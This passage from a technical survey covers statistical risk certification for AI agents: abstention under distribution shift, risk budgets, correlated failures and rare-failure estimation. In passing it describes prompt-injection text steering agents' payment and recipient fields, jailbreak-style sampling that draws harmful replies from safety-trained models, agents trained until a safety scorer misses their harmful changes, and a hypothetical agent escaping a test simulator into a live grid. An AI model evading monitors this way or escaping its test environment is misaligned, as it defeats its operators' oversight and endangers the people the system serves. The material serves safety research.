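After a shift, operators can score a small sample of new cases, estimate $\mu$ and use the floor to check whether the target is realistic before they calibrate anything. In Kotte's tests, a model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42 when labelling names in news articles, so a 10% target required it to refuse at least 36% of inputs. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24 and a floor of 16%. Improving the agent therefore does more to make a target achievable than tightening the statistics.

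### Tests under shift

Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as labelling names and answering questions. Without shift, the guarantees held up well. The most powerful method certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, and none exceeded its target on the main test data.

The results were very different when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. The data changed from news to social media, from news to Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to Google queries. The target was a 10% loss among answered inputs. A fixed threshold missed it in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the models answered almost nothing. If the models had answered every input in the new data, their average loss would have been between 40% and 84%.

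ACI also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, at every step size Kotte tried. This is weak evidence against ACI, because the printed rule appears to work backwards. When losses are above the target, it lowers the confidence required for an answer, which lets more answers through. The results fit this reading, since the smallest model refused only 1% of inputs on social media and had an average loss of 53%. A corrected version would probably still have missed the target, because ACI controls the average loss over all inputs, not just the answered ones.

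The monitor had no violations in the 16 transfers, but it refused essentially every input. The abstention floors ranged from 33% to 83%, so they don't fully explain the refusals. The confidence scores were also weak. The best one scored 0.65 at separating good from bad outputs on social media (a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing). The monitor was more useful with a 40% target, and one model that moved from news to social media answered 56% of inputs without a violation.

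Khosravi and Huo tested ten methods on medical and maths questions in 16 adversarial settings, with ten runs in each. They arranged a fixed set of questions in difficult orders, so the tests cover the effect of question order but not of new kinds of question. The table shows five of the methods. The last column counts the settings where a method never exceeded its limit and answered at least some questions.

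| Method | Broke its limit | Refused throughout | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Fixed conformal threshold | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Conformal weights for drift | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| ACI | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold tuned without a guarantee | 9 | 0 | 7 |

CSA was the only one of the ten methods that never broke its limit. The paper's abstract also describes it as "non-refusing" in every setting, but it refused in nine. By the count in the last column, CSA did no better than a threshold tuned without any guarantee, but in the nine settings where CSA refused, the tuned threshold broke its limit. Some of the refusals were probably unavoidable, since CSA also refused throughout at targets of 5% and 10% on the same medical questions in ordinary order.

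CSA did better in five tests where the model kept training between rounds. With targets between 15% and 40%, it had no violations in 100 runs and answered at least half of the questions in each test. But "no violation" is a lenient standard in at least one test. In the maths test, a violation meant that the failure rate exceeded the target plus a statistical margin after the first 500 released answers. In one run with a target of 40%, the failure rate reached 57.7% after that point without counting as a violation.

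### Refusing or risking a false guarantee

An agent that refuses everything meets any limit on failures, so a limit means little unless the agent also has to handle some cases. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) present a procedure that certifies a policy only if it can show that the policy handles at least a set share of new cases and keeps failures among them below a target. They assume covariate shift with a bounded density ratio, and use labelled old cases to check the failures and unlabelled new cases to check the share handled. In their simulations, halving the margin by which a policy met the requirements roughly quadrupled the number of labelled cases needed to certify it.

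Liu and colleagues prove that when only a limit on the density ratio is known, no procedure can reliably certify every policy that meets the requirements, however much data it has. The labelled cases show which old inputs the agent gets wrong, and the unlabelled cases show which new inputs arrive. When inputs almost never repeat, nothing links the two, so the shift might favour exactly the inputs that the agent gets wrong.

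The researchers tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings. With the exact density ratio, it certified a policy in 583 of them. When it estimated the ratio under an assumed structure for the shift, it certified a policy in only 8. None of these certificates was false. A method that treated its estimates as exact clearly broke the requirements in 662 settings. In a test on real data, where a question-answering system moved from Wikipedia passages to news stories, the procedure certified no policy. A later analysis suggested that no available policy could have met both requirements.

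These studies show that methods can often avoid a false guarantee under shift, but at strict targets they usually do it by refusing. For a grid operator, refusing is the better default as long as somebody can take over safely. A false certificate does more harm than no certificate because it may lead the operator to remove other safeguards. But refusals tend to come all at once, since a shift affects many tasks together. Engineers who normally take over 5% of the work could suddenly face all of it.

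Kotte suggests setting the target failure rate equal to the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of a failure. If calling an engineer costs £200 and a failed change costs £10,000, the target is 2%. If the agent can't meet that target on the new cases, raising the target to 40% would restore a valid guarantee, but failures could then cost an average of £4,000 per accepted task to save a £200 call.

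A better remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new setting. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained a model on one set of maths problems and recalibrated its abstention threshold on a few hundred labelled problems from a harder set. With a target of 6.5%, the model submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the new problems, compared with 30.3% when it submitted every finished answer. These percentages are shares of all problems, including those where the model abstained. It answered only about 22% of the problems, and roughly a quarter of those answers were wrong, so an operator who cares about the error rate among submitted answers would need to calibrate for that rate instead. The new threshold is also valid only until the cases change again, and an agent's own actions can change them.

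## Many tasks, long use and the agent's own effects

Even if the cases never change, a small risk on each action can become a large one over long use. If every action has an independent probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in $n$ actions is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 1% over 100 actions and 63% over 10,000. An agent that changes a grid setting every five minutes takes 10,000 actions in about five weeks.

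### Dividing a budget of risk

Harms are rarely independent, but the *union bound* holds anyway. The chance that at least one of several harms occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr[E_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }E_n]\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Pr[E_k].$$

The sum of the actions' risks can count a case twice if two harms occur in it, but it never leaves out a case in which harm occurs. A designer can therefore treat the total allowed risk as a budget and divide it among the actions. Divided equally over 10,000 actions, a 1% budget allows each action a risk of one in a million. Repeated quantilizing uses up the budget much faster, because the factors in its risk bound multiply.

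*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) applies the union bound to agents that inspect network traffic in steps, first classifying it and then identifying the type of attack. To keep the total error within 10% over three steps, each step may fail at most 3.3% of the time, so the agent has to pass more cases to an analyst. If the designer can instead bound each step's error at 3.3% given that the earlier steps succeeded, the bound on the total falls to 9.7%. The union bound is therefore only slightly looser when the total risk is low.

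A bigger difficulty is knowing each action's risk accurately enough. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the allowed failure probability evenly over $T$ steps and three components of risk. With a total of 5% and 1,000 steps, each share is 1 in 60,000. The theorem subtracts the error in the predicted probabilities from every share, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point would be 60 times as large as the share itself.

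Equal shares are impossible if the agent has no end date. The designer could give action $k$ a share of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, since these shares never add up to more than $\delta$. But with $\delta=1\%$, the thousandth action may carry a risk of only about one in 100 million, so the agent would soon have to abstain from nearly everything. Most operators would probably renew the budget every year instead. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one harm over ten independent years is 9.6%.

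A limit on the risk of a whole system may cover only a single use. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) divides one risk budget among the stages of a chain of language models, and allows the chain to be deployed only if every stage passes its own test. The guarantee is an average for one future query, so an operator who expects a million queries would also have to add up the risk across them.

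### Failures that come together

Correlated failures help some systems and harm others, as Li proves. Suppose two components each fail 5% of the time.

| System | Independent failures | Failures always together |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, where one failure is enough to cause harm | 9.75% | 5% |
| Backup, where harm requires both to fail | 0.25% | 5% |

Many safety arguments, such as the one about two detectors for dangerous commands, rely on the second row. If the detectors are copies of one model and all miss the same commands, adding more copies gives no extra protection against those commands.

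Running many copies of an agent also creates a risk that they fail together. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, and each has a daily probability of 1 in 10,000 of making a harmful change. If the copies fail independently, at least one fails on about 10% of days, and two or more fail on only about 0.5% of days. If they all share a fault and meet the same trigger, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 10,000. The average is 0.1 failures a day either way. Both cases can satisfy the same certificate limiting average harm per action, though a power grid that can absorb one bad change might collapse under 1,000.

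Using different models may not make failures independent. Li measured errors in a two-step pipeline with six open language models and two sets of network traffic. The correlation between errors in the two steps averaged 0.30. A comparison of same-model and different-model pairs suggested that the errors coincided because some inputs were hard for every model. The study covered one application with two steps, so it doesn't settle how often copies of an agent fail together elsewhere.

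Measuring the correlation takes a lot of data too. With a large enough sample, Li's bound from checking both steps together was 13.7% tighter than the union bound, but with a smaller sample it was looser. Li also proves that for three or more steps, data about pairs cannot determine the overall risk. For example, if three checks each miss 10% of dangerous commands and every pair misses 1% together, the failures look independent. But all three could still miss the same 1%, ten times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent.

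### What an average can hide

If a certificate limits failures to a share $\alpha$ of all cases, a group that makes up a share $p$ of those cases can have a failure rate as high as $\alpha/p$. With a limit of 2%, an agent could fail on every grid that serves a hospital if such grids made up 2% of its tasks. The multi-task certificate has the same weakness, because the few tasks that fall short under it may all be of one kind.

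*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in tool calls, the structured commands agents use to send an email or make a payment. An attacker can hide text in an email or web page to steer the agent. Such text does little harm if it influences the wording of a message, but a lot if it changes the account that receives a payment. The paper therefore gives each field in a call a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content, and applies conformal risk control to each role separately, with its own threshold and risk budget.

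The system scores a field by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. If the score is above the threshold for the field's role, the system blocks the field or restores a trusted value. Rahman and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from two benchmarks of attacks on agents. They split the data into calibration and test sets 20 times.

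Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall violation limit of 1% could allow a violation rate of about 8% among target fields. On one benchmark, a controller with an overall limit of 10% had an overall violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. The next table gives averages over the six models.

| Safeguard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if trusted values are restored | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
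|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Conformal limit on the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate limits stopped every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. The fixed threshold seems a better compromise only while conditions stay the same. Across eight changes of model or type of attack, it met a 2% limit on target violations 61% of the time, while the method with separate limits always met it. In another test, fixed thresholds set separately for each role also met the limit every time. Separating by role therefore seems to matter more for robustness than the conformal calculation, which gives no guarantee after such changes without new calibration data.

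The agents in these recordings could not respond to a blocked call, so completion rates may differ in live use. The guarantee covers only the values in the fields, not the choice of tool, the order of calls or an action the agent should have taken but didn't.

**Data requirements.** With $n$ calibration cases for a group, conformal risk control can't certify a limit below $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 cases in every group. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 target fields per model, but never more than 22 credential fields, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk roles. If credentials made up 5% of such a pool, a 1% limit on the pool would allow a 20% violation rate for credentials.

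The 300 clean tests that support a 1% limit with 95% confidence cover only one group. If an operator has 50 kinds of task and wants 95% confidence that all 50 limits hold together, each limit needs higher confidence and therefore more data. That takes 688 clean tests of each kind, or 34,400 in total. If one kind makes up only one request in 1,000, random sampling would take about 688,000 requests to find enough of them. Evaluators can seek out rare cases instead, but only for groups that somebody has thought to define.

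### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are so serious that an operator would want to limit their probability to one in a million per action. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, evaluators need about 3 million independent trials without a failure. These would take nearly six years if run one after another at a minute each. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

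Estimating a rare rate precisely takes even more runs than ruling one out. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that it takes around 10 million runs to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. Yet much rarer failures can occur in widely used systems. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

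*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small test misses rare failures. It tests five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one reply to each, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

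Their remedy is *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, draw $k$ replies $x_i$ from the altered model, and correct for the change:

$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of a reply under the original and altered models, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence is weighted by 0.001. The reply appears about 50 times in 500 samples from the altered model, which gives the correct estimate of 0.01%.

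The method's estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, because most samples would miss that failure. An estimate for one wording of a request also may not hold for other wordings. Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 0.19.

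Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure a failure where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare. They start with a model before and after safety training, and push its output probabilities in the opposite direction to the change that training made. Let $\alpha$ measure this push, with $-1$ for the safety-trained model and 0 for the original. From one batch of failures at $\alpha^*$, they estimate both the failure rate $\hat P_*$ and the slope $\hat s$ of its logarithm. The slope is the average rate at which the log-probability of each failed output changes with $\alpha$. The estimate at any other level is

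$$\hat P(\alpha)=\hat P_*\,e^{(\alpha-\alpha^*)\hat s}.$$

In one test, the model had to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through its running time. At $\alpha^*=4.5$, it failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. Suppose the slope implied that the failure rate falls by a factor of 5 per unit toward the safety-trained model, which is 5.5 units away. The estimated rate for that model would be about 1 in 58,000. If the true factor averaged 4 over that distance, the rate would be about 1 in 17,000. The method therefore depends on the slope staying roughly constant over a range where nobody has measured it.

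Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. About 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly.

A third method forecasts how dangerous the worst requests will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad reply for each test request and fit a curve to the ten highest. If $Q(n)$ is the probability expected for the worst of $n$ requests, then on this curve $-\ln(-\ln Q(n))$ rises linearly with $\ln n$. If, for example, each tenfold increase in requests halved $-\ln Q(n)$, a worst probability of 0.03% among 1,000 requests would grow to about 2% among 10,000 and 13% among 100,000.

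In tests with requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The researchers assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model would violate.

With these methods, it takes much less work to estimate the risk of a known kind of failure, but they don't prove a limit on that risk. Each method also needs a person or program that can recognise the failure, so none can replace the 3 million trials for a harm that nobody has described.

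### When the agent changes the data

An agent's own decisions can cause distribution shift. A grid agent that tries bolder settings will meet situations that its cautious predecessor never did, and its choice of what to try next depends on what happened before. Ordinary conformal methods assume that every order of the cases is equally likely, which is false here.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, correct for this by weighting the cases. For each case, they add up the probabilities of all the orders in which it comes last, then divide by the total for all orders. Suppose an agent has tried a cautious setting and a bold one, both successfully. It starts with the cautious setting with probability 0.9, and after a success there it tries the bold one with probability 0.8. If it starts with the bold setting and succeeds,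 it tries the cautious one next with probability 0.2. The two orders have probabilities proportional to

$$0.9\times0.8=0.72\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.1\times0.2=0.02.$$

The bold case therefore gets 97% of the weight, instead of the 50% it would get if both orders were equally likely. The chance of success cancels out of this calculation as long as it is always the same for a given setting. The designer then needs only the agent's choice probabilities, which software can record.

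The theorem covers any joint distribution with a probability density, but calculating its weights exactly is rarely practical. Twenty cases can be ordered in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights from the last few steps. In simulated protein design and in tasks where the agent chose its own training data, their prediction intervals contained the true value as often as intended, while those from standard methods did so less often. But some of their intervals were infinitely wide and therefore excluded no values.

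**Choosing a new policy.** These weights apply to a policy that somebody has already fixed. A developer who estimates the risk of many policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk the data understate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build the choice into the guarantee. They combine a safe policy $\pi_0$ with a new policy $\pi$ that has been trained for performance:

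$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big\{\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big\}.$$

The number $\beta$ limits how far the new policy can raise the probability of an action, much as a quantilizer's cap does. The algorithm starts with a very low $\beta$ and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the safe policy's data to estimate the risk, adds an allowance for the next case, and stops when the total exceeds the target $\alpha$. It then uses the last value that passed. With exact weights,

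$$\mathbb E[\text{loss}]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ limits the average relative change in $\beta$ when one calibration case replaces another. With a target of 5%, a largest loss of 1 and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound is 6.9%.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of biological sequence design, where some sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, the share of the agent's proposals that were infeasible soon rose above 80%. With the cap set somewhat above 60%, the agent found slightly better sequences than without it, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate is tolerable when a failure wastes one simulated test. A grid operator might want a rate of 0.01%, which would require about 10,000 calibration cases even with equal weights, because of the allowance for the next case.

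The guarantee also assumes that only the agent's choices change, while the situations it starts from and the consequences of each action stay the same. But other people and machines may respond to the new policy. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that remains valid after other agents have adapted to it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes the threshold from the old policy and adds a correction for how much the new one could change the results, which requires a known limit on that change. Engineers can sometimes derive such a limit for a machine, but finding one for colleagues who gradually stop checking an agent's work would be much harder.

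**Training on the test.** Developers can also make a safety score unreliable by training the agent to do well on it, as in the example of the learned cost model. A risk model that once caught 95% of harmful changes to the grid software might catch almost none of those the agent still makes if the agent has learned to make the kinds it misses. The old calibration cases contain few changes of this kind, so a threshold based on them is no longer valid. Developers can guard against this by keeping the final scorer and test cases out of training, but they lose that protection if they adjust the agent after each test and reuse the same cases. Anytime-valid monitors allow repeated checks, but they still depend on each outcome being judged correctly.

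**Tests with real effects.** Most of these calculations assume that the model or the score includes everything the agent affects. If a grid agent under test found a way from the simulator into the live network, any damage there would not appear in the simulator's results, and the certified failure rate could stay low. The tests would also add to the operator's exposure. If the agent escaped in one trial in a million, the 3 million trials needed to rule out a higher rate would have a 95% chance of causing at least one escape.
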